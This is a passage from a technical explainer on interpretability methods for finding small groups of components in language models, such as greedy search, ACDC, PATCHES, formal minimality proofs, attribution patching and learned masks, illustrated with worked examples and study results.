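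They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. In all three groups of layers, its choices gave higher accuracy on the test questions than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. Its choices also gave higher accuracy than those made with LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero and ignores interactions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the fitted equation in the later layers than in the early ones.

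The experiment shows that a search based on interactions can work on heads in a fairly large model, but the evidence is limited. The test had 111 questions, so one answer changes the accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and small differences could be due to chance. The experiment didn't compare the method with greedy search or gradient methods. Each search covered three neighbouring layers, so it couldn't find interacting heads that were further apart, such as one in layer 2 and one in layer 15.

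Ninety-six heads form 4,560 pairs, so 5,000 tests would have been enough to measure every pair directly. This would have required no assumption about sparsity, though it would have shown how pairs behave in an otherwise intact model, which isn't the same as predicting what survives heavy pruning. Sampling saves tests only for larger groups or more heads. Testing all 142,880 triples would have taken 67 hours, and testing every pair among all 1,024 heads would take ten days. In other experiments, Butler and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the number of tests should be proportional to n log n. At the same rate as here, that gives about 82,000 tests for 1,024 heads, which would take 39 hours.

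### When effects aren't sparse

With 100 important heads out of 1,024, searching in blocks of 32 can take more tests than checking each head separately. SPEX similarly fails when too many coefficients are large, because it starts from those that are alone in their sum. If 50 large coefficients fall at random into 256 sums, about 83% are alone. With 1,000 large coefficients, only 2% are, so SPEX has very few to start from.

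Redundancy can break the assumption even if only a few heads are involved. Wang and colleagues found three copying heads and eight influential backups in GPT-2 small. Suppose that a behaviour survived until all eleven were removed. If each test removed a random half of the model's heads, all eleven would be gone in only one test out of 2,048, so the loss would appear in two or three of 5,000 tests. The effect would also be spread over 2,048 coefficients, each no larger than 1/2,048 of the total, so the behaviour would be neither sparse nor low-degree in the form that SPEX uses, even though it has a simple description.

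ProxySPEX also has trouble with components that matter only in combination, because a tree adds one component at a time and is unlikely to pick them. This isn't a problem in the four-component example. When a random half of the components is missing, b has an average effect of 0.30, so the tree will find b and then c. But Butler and colleagues also simulated a function made of ten random groups of five, with no effects from smaller groups, and the trees fitted it poorly even though it was sparse.

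Replacing half of the components may also put the network in a state it never normally enters, and interactions measured in that state might not exist in the intact model. Replacing 1% at a time avoids this, but then both members of a given pair are replaced in only one test out of 10,000.

Researchers can detect many of these failures by using the fitted equation to predict the results for random groups left out of the fit. Both SPEX papers measure accuracy this way on their input tasks. If the predictions are poor, the listed interactions aren't reliable. This test can still miss a rare effect like that of the eleven heads, because hardly any of the random groups would trigger it. Once the search has proposed a final group, researchers can replace all its members at once on new prompts to measure their joint effect without relying on the equation.

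## Top-k selection, greedy search and pruning

ProxySPEX fits an equation to the results of thousands of random tests, then chooses a group. Building the group directly is simpler. A researcher can take the components with the largest individual effects, add components one at a time, or start with the whole network and remove components. These methods need few tests because they try only a tiny fraction of the possible groups, but they can miss the best group without any sign that they have.

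### Two ways to build a group

Top-k selection uses only the separate effects:

1. Replace each component on its own and record its effect.
2. Sort the components by effect.
3. Take the first k, and replace them all in one run to measure their joint effect.

Greedy search measures the remaining components again after every choice:

1. Start with an empty group S.
2. For every component i outside S, replace S and i in the same run and record v(S ∪ {i}).
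3. Add the component that gives the highest joint effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S has k members.

The table shows greedy search on the four-component example. Each entry is the amount a component would add to the joint effect if selected in that round.

| Round | a | b | c | d | Choice | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 | a | 0.30 |
| 2 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 | b (tied with c) | 0.35 |
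| 3 | – | – | 0.55 | −0.20 | c | 0.90 |
| 4 | – | – | – | −0.20 | d | 0.70 |

For a group of two, greedy search returns component a with either b or c, for a joint effect of 0.35. Top-k selection makes the same choice using only the first row. Both methods miss the pair b and c, which has a joint effect of 0.60.

For a group of three, both methods find {a, b, c}, the best group of any size. Top-k selection finds it because b and c happen to rank next, and greedy search finds it because c becomes valuable once b is in the group. A small gain in one round is a poor reason to stop greedy search. A researcher who stopped when a round added less than 0.10 would have stopped at a and missed the gain of 0.55.

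It can also help to select more components than needed and then remove the extras. To find a pair, greedy search can pick three components and then drop the one whose removal lowers the score least. Dropping b or c from {a, b, c} leaves a score of 0.35, while dropping a leaves 0.60, so this method finds the best pair, {b, c}.

Top-k selection and greedy search differ more when effects overlap. Suppose that x and y carry the same information, so that replacing x, y or both has an effect of 0.30, and that z independently adds 0.20. Top-k selection takes x and y, for a joint effect of 0.30. Greedy search takes x and then z, because y adds nothing once x is included, for a joint effect of 0.50.

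This kind of overlap is likely among neurons. Vig and colleagues found that a neuron often had a similar effect to the neuron in the same position one layer later. A comparison with shuffled positions suggested that this pattern was less likely to be a coincidence in the higher layers. The pattern is consistent with each layer adding to the residual stream. Top-k selection can therefore fill several of its k places with neurons that carry the same signal.

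The next table gives the compute needed to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The times are for 3,000 prompts at an assumed 1,000 forward passes per second, as before.

| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | 144 | 7 minutes |
| Greedy search | 1,395 | 70 minutes |
| Greedy removal, from 144 heads down to ten | 10,385 | 8.7 hours |
| Every group of ten | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 73 million years |

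Greedy search for a group of 10 among 144 heads takes 144 tests in the first round, 143 in the second, and so on down to 135 in the tenth. Greedy removal starts with every component replaced and repeatedly restores the one that reduces the joint effect least. It takes more tests because it has to restore 134 heads to leave 10.

Removal has an advantage when components back each other up, because it starts with all the backups already gone. In the four-component example, it first restores d, which raises the effect from 0.70 to 0.90, and then a, which lowers it to 0.60, leaving b and c. But removal can fail where effects overlap. Suppose that x alone has an effect of 0.50, that y and z have 0.30 each and 0.60 together, and that x adds nothing to the pair. Removal restores x first because y and z make it redundant, and ends with only y or z, which has an effect of 0.30, whereas top-k selection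 would have picked x immediately.

### Ten heads and four hundred neurons

Vig and colleagues used top-k selection and greedy search on attention heads in GPT-2 small. They used sentences from the Winobias dataset, which were like the earlier one about a nurse and a farmer. Replacing ten heads was enough to match the effect of replacing all 144. The first six heads that greedy search picked were all in layers 4 and 5.

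The share of heads needed changed little with model size, staying between 6% and 8% in the distilled, small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. On Winogender, a similar dataset, it was 4% or 5%.

Ten heads can have as large an effect as all 144 even if the other 134 matter. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so heads with opposite effects partly cancel when all 144 are included. A search can therefore match the effect of the full set with only a few heads, by choosing heads that increase the effect and leaving out those that reduce it. In the four-component example, {a, b, c} has a larger effect than the whole network, but d still affects the output.

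The choice of sentences also made a strong effect more likely. For this analysis, the researchers excluded every sentence on which swapping the pronoun had a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences. Testing the same ten heads on other sentences would show how much the result depends on this selection.

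To select neurons, Vig and colleagues used the prompts about nurses and other professions. They ranked the neurons at the profession word by their individual effects and selected them in sets of 96. Replacing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of replacing all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it.

Vig and colleagues did not try greedy search on neurons because it would have taken too much computation. GPT-2 small has 9,984 neurons if the embeddings count as a layer, and choosing 4% of them (about 400) greedily takes 3.9 million tests. At 1,000 passes per second, running those tests on all 2,873 prompts in the dataset would take 130 days, whereas measuring every neuron once would take eight hours. They mention faster variants that sample candidates or add many neurons at a time, but leave them for future work.

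Ten heads and 400 neurons are upper limits on the number of components needed, because neither method is certain to find the best group. The limit is probably looser for neurons, since top-k selection can't avoid choosing neurons that duplicate each other. For heads, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect. If effects added up exactly, top-k selection and greedy search would both find the best group.

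### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search has a guarantee if the function it maximises meets two conditions. The function must be monotone, meaning that adding a component never lowers the joint effect. It must also be submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. A component adds at least as much to a small group as it does to any larger group containing the small one:

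v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S ⊆ T and i is not in T.

For example, a new security camera covers more new floor when a building already has two cameras than when it has twenty.

Under these conditions, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect for a group of k. Vig and colleagues take this result from a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and Wolsey. To see why it holds, let V be the effect of the best group of k, and let S be the group that greedy search has built so far.

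1. Adding the whole best group to S would bring the effect to at least V, because the function is monotone. Its members would therefore add at least V − v(S) between them.
2. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those k members would add at least (V − v(S))/k if it joined S on its own.
3. Greedy search picks the component that adds most, so its choice adds at least that much. Each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.
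4. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × V, which is always less than V/e.

For a group of two, the guarantee is 75%. In the four-component example, greedy search gets 0.35 out of 0.60, or 58%. It can fall below the guarantee because the example breaks both conditions. Adding d lowers the effect, and c adds 0.05 to an empty group but 0.55 to a group that contains b. The percentage can be even lower. If b and c had no separate effects but a joint effect of 100, greedy search would still choose a first and end with 0.30 out of 100.

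Vig and colleagues say that their measure also breaks both conditions, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to their ten heads. They call the measure "submodular-like" and treat the greedy algorithm as a reasonable heuristic. A randomised version guarantees 1/e (about 37%) of the best possible value for submodular functions that aren't monotone, but this wouldn't apply to their measure either, because it still requires diminishing returns. They preferred the ordinary version because it is easier to interpret.

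In a search that replaces components, backups directly violate diminishing returns, because replacing one component makes its backup more important. Components that work only together violate it when a search restores components in an altered run. So the guarantee doesn't hold in the cases where a search for groups would be most useful.

### Removing connections with ACDC

Removal is also the usual way to look for a small circuit that preserves a behaviour. The best-known automated method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It removes connections between components rather than whole components. This is possible because a head's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so a researcher can change one component's contribution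 to that head alone.

1. Start with the whole network and save its activations on a set of altered prompts.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input. At each one, go through its incoming connections.
3. For each connection, replace what the component receives with the value from the altered prompt. Keep all earlier removals in place.
4. Compare the next-token probabilities with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out. Otherwise, put it back.

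A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. But τ limits only the damage from each removal. If a thousand removals each do slightly less than τ of damage, the total could be almost 1,000τ, so the finished circuit needs a separate test of faithfulness.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had already found by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small complete phrases such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. The earlier researchers had also identified all 68, which covered all five types of component in the known circuit. This is good evidence that removing connections can find real structure, though a circuit found by hand isn't necessarily complete.

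ACDC needs at most one test per connection. With 100 prompts per test and 1,000 forward passes per second, 32,000 tests take 53 minutes. Working backwards from the output avoids some tests, because once a component has lost every route to the output, its inputs no longer need testing. However, each test depends on the results of the previous ones, so they can't all run in parallel as the tests for top-k selection can. Comparing 20 thresholds also requires running the search 20 times.

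The four-component example shows two kinds of component that a removal search can lose. For simplicity, suppose the search removes whole components in the order a, b, c, d, measures loss as the drop in the output measure, and uses τ = 0.10.

| Component | Increase in loss if removed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | keep |
| b | 0.05 | remove |
| c | 0.55 | keep |
| d | −0.20 | remove |

The search returns {a, c}. Component b is missing because c can replace it. If c had come before b in the order, the search would have kept b instead. Component d is missing because it works against the behaviour, so the circuit scores higher without it. The circuit therefore omits half of the components that affect the output, although it scores 0.15 higher than the full network.

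Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces the problem with d but doesn't remove it. The divergence counts a change in the probabilities as a loss in either direction, but Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC still tends to miss the heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit that push against the right answer. They also found that the results depended heavily on the threshold and the output measure, and that the order in which ACDC visits components affects which circuit it finds.

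The backup heads in the same circuit are harder for the search to keep because they do little until the copying heads are removed. Removing a backup while the copying heads still work hardly changes the output, so the search would remove it whichever output measure it used. A lower threshold might keep some of the backups, but it would also keep many connections that contribute just as little and do not act as backups.

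### Early removals and an evolutionary alternative

A removal search never reconsiders a component that it has dropped. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) argue that an early removal may therefore prevent the search from finding the smallest circuits. In the four-component example, suppose that a circuit passes if its output stays within 0.10 of normal in either direction. From the full network, a search can remove only b or c, because removing a changes the output by 0.30 and removing d changes it by 0.20. After either removal, it can't remove anything else, so it always ends with three components. The smaller circuit {b, c} would also pass, but the search could reach it only by removing a and d together, so that their effects offset each other.

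As an alternative, van Breda and Acar developed PATCHES, which changes many components at a time. They applied it to NeSymReS, a model for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. The model has an encoder that reads the numbers and a decoder that writes the formula one symbol at a time. They looked for the heads and MLPs in the encoder that make the model write a particular symbol, such as "sin".

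PATCHES uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES:

1. Draw 40 candidates from a multivariate normal distribution. Each candidate has one number per component, and a number above 0.5 means that the component is left out.
2. Patch everything outside each candidate circuit and score the result.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates. Adjust its covariances too, so that components which did well together are more likely to appear together.
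4. Repeat for 250 generations.

The score to minimise is

F(C) = |C| + 100 × Σ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)),

where |C| is the number of components, Sᵢ(C) is the circuit's result on performance measure i, and Tᵢ is the required level. Falling one percentage point short on an accuracy target therefore costs as much as one extra component. At the end, an ordinary removal search looks for anything superfluous, but it rarely finds a smaller circuit.

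Van Breda and Acar ran this for eight symbols with different kinds of patching and performance measures, which gave 28 circuits. They used 100 formulas for each symbol to find and evaluate the circuits and another 400 to check whether they generalised. Thirteen circuits met all three of the criteria: the circuit had to perform within ten percentage points of the full model, patching it had to push performance below 25%, and no single component could be superfluous.

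Many of the failures had little to do with the search. For addition, patching every component in the encoder with activations from altered inputs still left the right symbol among the model's top three choices 99% of the time. With that kind of patch, a circuit was very unlikely to meet the second criterion when performance was measured by top-three accuracy. The result was much clearer for the sine circuit found with average activations. Its 57 components put the right symbol in the top three every time, and patching them reduced that figure to zero.

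The comparison method was iterative patching, which removes components one at a time, alternating backward and forward sweeps through the layers until it can remove no more. Its circuits were larger overall than those from PATCHES. Two of them, one for logarithms and one for sine, also failed on the 400 new formulas, while the matching PATCHES circuits passed.

These results fit the claim that early removals trap the search, but they don't isolate the cause, because PATCHES also used far more tests. It scored 10,000 candidates for each circuit, whereas a sweep over an encoder with roughly 108 components takes about 108 tests. That many tests would cover dozens of runs of iterative patching in different orders. If the smallest circuit from those runs were still larger than the PATCHES circuits, the explanation would have to be that some components can only be removed together, like a and d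 in the example.

Van Breda and Acar also tested a version of top-k selection. They ranked the components by how much patching each one alone changed the output. They started from a fully patched encoder and restored components in that order until the circuit was good enough. For sine, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the circuit needed almost every component.

This result looks very different from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, but the two studies also used different tests. Vig and colleagues asked how many components they had to change to produce a large effect, while Van Breda and Acar asked how many had to work normally for the model to succeed. The second test is stricter because it requires every necessary component. The encoder's computation also seems to be spread across many components, since even the circuits that PATCHES found contained 40% to 78% of the encoder.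 Components' separate effects may be a better guide where a few components account for most of the behavior.

### Proving that a circuit is minimal

None of these searches can show how close a circuit is to the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives procedures, with proofs, for four kinds of minimality. The last column of the table gives the number of tests for a network with 31 components.

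| Kind of minimality | Meaning | Procedure | Tests for 31 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is indispensable | Repeated halving | 5 |
| Locally minimal | The circuit fails if any one member goes | Sweeps that repeat until nothing can go | Up to 496 |
| Subset-minimal | The circuit fails if any set of members goes | One sweep, under a condition explained below | 31 |
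| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | Hitting sets | Up to 4,991 if the search stops at sets of three |

A single sweep can miss components that become removable later. Suppose the allowed change in the four-component example is 0.15 and the sweep tests a, b, c and d in that order. It keeps a, removes b, keeps c and removes d, leaving {a, c}. With b and d gone, the output is 0.15 above normal. Removing a now lowers the output by 0.30, to 0.15 below normal. This is still within the limit, so a second sweep removes a and leaves {c}.

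Repeated sweeps still test only one removal at a time, so they can miss groups of components that can only be removed together. Hadad and colleagues give a small example in which three neurons each hold the positive input x, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. Removing any one neuron changes the output to 0 or 2x, but removing the first and second together leaves it at x. The full network is therefore locally minimal, even though the third neuron alone would be enough.

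Such cases cannot occur if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. A single sweep then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The sweep keeps a component only if the circuit at that point fails without it. The finished circuit is a subset of that circuit, so by monotonicity any part of the finished circuit that lacks the component also fails.

Ordinary tests of faithfulness aren't monotonic. With an allowed change of 0.10, {b, c} passes but {a, b, c} fails, because a no longer offsets d. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by using a much stricter test. The circuit must stay close to the full network for every input in a continuous region, such as all versions of an image with small pixel changes. It must also do so for every set of values that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region at least as large.

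Adding a component to the circuit then makes the test easier to pass. Before, the circuit had to pass for every value the component might take. Now it has to pass only for the value that the actual input produces, which the earlier test already covered. The proof also assumes that activations from different inputs can be combined freely and still count as possible values. This is a strong assumption, because components in a real network tend to vary together.

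Sampling can't prove that a circuit works for every input in a region, so Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output. They join the full network and the circuit into one network and use the verifier to check whether the two scores for the correct class can ever differ by more than a set amount.

The proofs make a sweep much more reliable, but they take far longer. In one experiment, researchers set the components outside each circuit to zero and checked whether the circuit still worked when the input changed slightly.

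| Network | Average size: samples | Average size: proofs | Sample-based circuits that held up | Time: samples | Time: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
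| Runway images (TaxiNet), 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The circuits found with proofs all worked throughout the region, as the proofs guarantee. They were only slightly larger than those found by the sample-based search, so that search usually missed just a few components needed for other inputs in the region.

To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal breaks the full network. With a monotonic test, every circuit that passes must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set that overlaps all of them is the smallest circuit. Suppose that a behaviour needs x and either y or z. The procedure works as follows:

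1. Test every single component. Only {x} is a blocking set, so the smallest overlapping set is {x}. Any working circuit must have at least one member, but {x} alone fails the test.
2. Test the pairs that don't contain x. Now {y, z} is also a blocking set, and the smallest overlapping sets are {x, y} and {x, z}.
3. Test one of these as a circuit. It passes, so no smaller circuit exists.

Finding the smallest overlapping set is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it quickly. The procedure is also useful when stopped early, because every intermediate answer is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

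Hadad and colleagues tested minimality only on the digit network with 31 neurons. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 50 images and stopped at blocking sets of three. In some runs, the single sweep found a circuit at the lower size limit, which proves it was the smallest possible. Repeated halving finished fastest but gave larger circuits, and the blocking-set method took longest.

The proofs cover one image and small changes to it, so they don't show that the same neurons are the smallest circuit for recognising a digit in general. The tests are also slow, taking about 20 seconds each on the digit network in the experiment with zero replacement. GPT-2 small has 497,784 sets of up to three heads, and testing them one after another would take 115 days even at that speed. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

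## Gradient estimates and learned masks

Top-k selection and greedy search need at least one test for every component. Attribution patching instead estimates every component's effect in a single calculation, using a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount. Learning a mask also uses gradients, but recalculates them as the group changes, so it can account for interactions between components.

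### Estimating every effect at once

Suppose the neuron from the subject–verb agreement example has an activation of 2.0 on "The key" and 0.5 on "The keys", and the gradient on "The key" is 0.2 (the numbers are invented). If the gradient were constant between the two activations, overwriting 2.0 with 0.5 would lower the output measure m by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. The measured effect was 0.35. The estimate is slightly off because the gradient changes between the two activations.

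In general, let ∇ᵢm be the gradient of m with respect to component i's activation, calculated on the normal run. Then

v({i}) ≈ ∇ᵢm · (zᵢ − zᵢ′),

where zᵢ is the normal activation and zᵢ′ the replacement. For a head, both factors are vectors, and the dot multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save every activation.
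2. Run it on the normal prompt and save every activation again.
3. Do one backward pass from m. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, works from the output back to the input and gives the gradient at every activation on the way.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two saved activations.

The number of passes attribution patching needs doesn't depend on the number of components. At 1,000 passes per second, measuring each of GPT-2 small's 9,984 neurons individually on 2,873 prompts takes eight hours. Attribution patching takes about 12 seconds, if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

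Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to choose which components to test with real interventions, starting from the top of the ranking. These tests reveal any estimate that is too high, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never tested, so their corrections target these false negatives. They average the absolute values of the estimates over many prompts so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. A search for groups still needs the signs, because without them d would outrank b and c in the four-component example.

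### Flat slopes and cancelling effects

Gradients are misleading where a function is flat. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which barely responds to small changes in the scores once one position has nearly all the attention. If only one key vector varies, the weight on its position is a sigmoid function of a score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If replacing the key vector lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but the slope predicts a drop of only 0.02.

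Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a factual prompt in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention components.

The other failure occurs when a component affects the output through routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, the total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

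Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a network with 12 layers, dropping the example's later layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.10 / 11 = 0.10. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component is no longer easy to overlook. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, though reusing intermediate results nearly halves the computation.

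Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the misses. Of the three neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most in one test, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

AtP* combines both corrections, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. GradDrop helps less when the estimates are averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. In that case, they suggest correcting only the attention weights and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

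### Integrated gradients and scores for connections

Integrated gradients, a method first developed for measuring the importance of inputs, uses slopes along the whole path between the two activations. For a single component,

v({i}) = (average of ∇ᵢm between zᵢ′ and zᵢ) · (zᵢ − zᵢ′),

and this is exact if the average covers every point on the path. A few points are often enough. In the sigmoid example, the slopes at scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1 give an estimated drop of 0.89, very close to the true 0.88.

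Integrated gradients requires a forward and a backward pass for each intermediate value of a component's activation. Replacing the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Integrated gradients therefore saves computation only when many components share the same passes, for example when all the neurons in a layer change together. The estimates for individual neurons are then no longer exact, because the other neurons have changed too.

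EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same runs to score every connection in the network. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores a connection from component u to component w by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at w's input. One backward pass therefore covers every connection. EAP-IG averages that gradient over several runs in which the embeddings of the altered prompt change step by step into those of the normal prompt. With five steps, computing the gradients takes about five times as long as in EAP, regardless of the number of connections.

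Gradient estimates make it possible to compare many circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) scored the more than 79,000 connections of Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits. Testing each connection directly would have taken about five million interventions, even with one prompt per kind. The rankings for problems with a longer first number differed from those for problems with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. A group selected using one kind of addition problem may therefore be wrong for another.

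### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass by replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a prediction back through a network. In practice, the backward pass holds constant the attention weights, the number that normalisation divides by, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

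A test on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models compared attribution patching and RelP with real interventions. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains over attribution patching were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, which are coarse components for which Kramár and colleagues had expected plain gradients to do badly.

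However, because the modified backward pass holds the attention weights constant, it leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. The steering heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit work this way, so the estimates could miss some important components even if the correlation across all components is high.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error instead. If δ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, attribution patching leaves out the term ½δᵀHδ and a smaller remainder. The term captures how the slope changes. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

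In one study, most of the error in the gradient estimates came from the layers after the neuron. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. This helps explain why correcting for one nonlinearity at a time, as AtP* does for the softmax, can leave large errors.

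Adding the missing term in five steps along the path reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. But correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes per step, so for a short list of suspect heads it is simpler to replace each one and measure the result. Zhang and Wang also describe Guided-AP, which makes a few such measurements and uses them to learn the systematic errors in the remaining estimates.

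### Why better estimates don't solve the group problem

All these corrections bring the estimates closer to the components' separate effects. In the four-component example, perfect estimates for b and c would be 0.05 each, for a sum of 0.10, but replacing both has an effect of 0.60. Ranking groups by summed gradient scores is top-k selection with estimated effects, so it misses the same groups.

Mueller and colleagues advise against summing gradient scores because of interaction, redundancy and nonlinear composition. The table gives a made-up example of each, in which x and y both fall from 1 to 0.

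| Problem | Output | Sum of gradient scores | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: the output needs both | x × y | 2 | 1 |
| Redundancy: either one is enough | x + y − xy | 0 | 1 |
| Nonlinear composition: a later neuron has a threshold | max(0, x + y − 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

The redundant pair gets a score of zero because the slope for x is 1 − y, which is zero when y is 1. The sum can therefore be too high or too low, and its size doesn't indicate which.

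Measuring every separate effect exactly, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) did in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, doesn't solve the problem. They prove that a group's joint effect is the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more members. The four-component example has 11 such terms, and only the one for b and c is nonzero. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million. When they ablated the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by roughly 4.7. It fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 of the model's heads.

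They also show that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations. They ranked attention heads by the effect of replacing them in a normal run and by the effect of restoring them in an altered run. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For name completion in GPT-2 medium, where the altered prompt used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15. Closely matched prompts should also make gradient estimates more accurate, because the activations change less.

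Second derivatives contain information about how pairs of components interact. For two heads in the same layer, where neither receives the other's output, the interaction is approximately −δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ describes how a change in one head alters the gradient for the other. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because the number of calculations would grow with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small's heads form only 10,296 pairs, so replacing every pair and measuring the effect would be just as easy as calculating these terms.

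### Learning a mask

A learned mask searches over groups directly. Every component gets a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1, and passes on

gᵢzᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)zᵢ′.

An open gate (1) leaves the component alone, and a closed gate (0) replaces its activation. Training changes the gates while the model's own weights stay fixed. In most versions, it looks for the smallest set of open gates that preserves the model's output:

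minimise E[L(M_g(x), M(x))] + λ Σ gᵢ,

where M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M_g(x) is the output with the gates in place, L measures how far apart they are, and E averages over prompts. L is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty λ is the price of keeping a component, and takes the place of the fixed tolerance ε in the second search problem.

When all gates are open, the slope of m with respect to gᵢ is ∇ᵢm · (zᵢ − zᵢ′), which is the attribution patching estimate. Unlike attribution patching, training recalculates this slope as the other gates move. In the four-component example, suppose that closing a gate halfway has half the effect of closing it fully. The slope for c is then 0.05 when b's gate is open, 0.30 when it is half closed and 0.55 when it is closed, so c becomes more important as b's gate closes.

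Kramár and colleagues point out that a mask needs a fast estimate of every component's effect given the current state of the others.

### Making the gates binary

A gate at 0.5 doesn't show whether its component belongs to the group. A network with many half-open gates may work well but fail when a researcher rounds them to 0 or 1. Li and Janson note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that training the gates directly can also leave them stuck at such intermediate values. A common solution is to train a probability distribution for each gate and draw new gate values at every step.

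The HardConcrete distribution produces a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly at both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a stretched range of −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. Many draws therefore leave a gate fully open (1) or closed (0), but the values in between still provide gradients. Training shifts each gate's distribution towards one end.

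Li and Janson's own method, uniform gradient sampling, gives each connection k an estimated probability θₖ of belonging to the circuit. With w = θₖ(1 − θₖ), it sets the gate to

- a random value between 0 and 1 with probability w,
- 1 with probability θₖ − w/2,
- 0 with probability 1 − θₖ − w/2.

The method updates θₖ using only the runs in which the gate takes an intermediate value. This happens in a quarter of runs at θₖ = 0.5 but only 9% at 0.9, so most updates are to connections whose θₖ is near 0.5. As in integrated gradients, the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the full change from opening the gate. But here the other gates vary from run to run, so the estimate reflects a connection's effect in many partial networks.

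### Four kinds of mask

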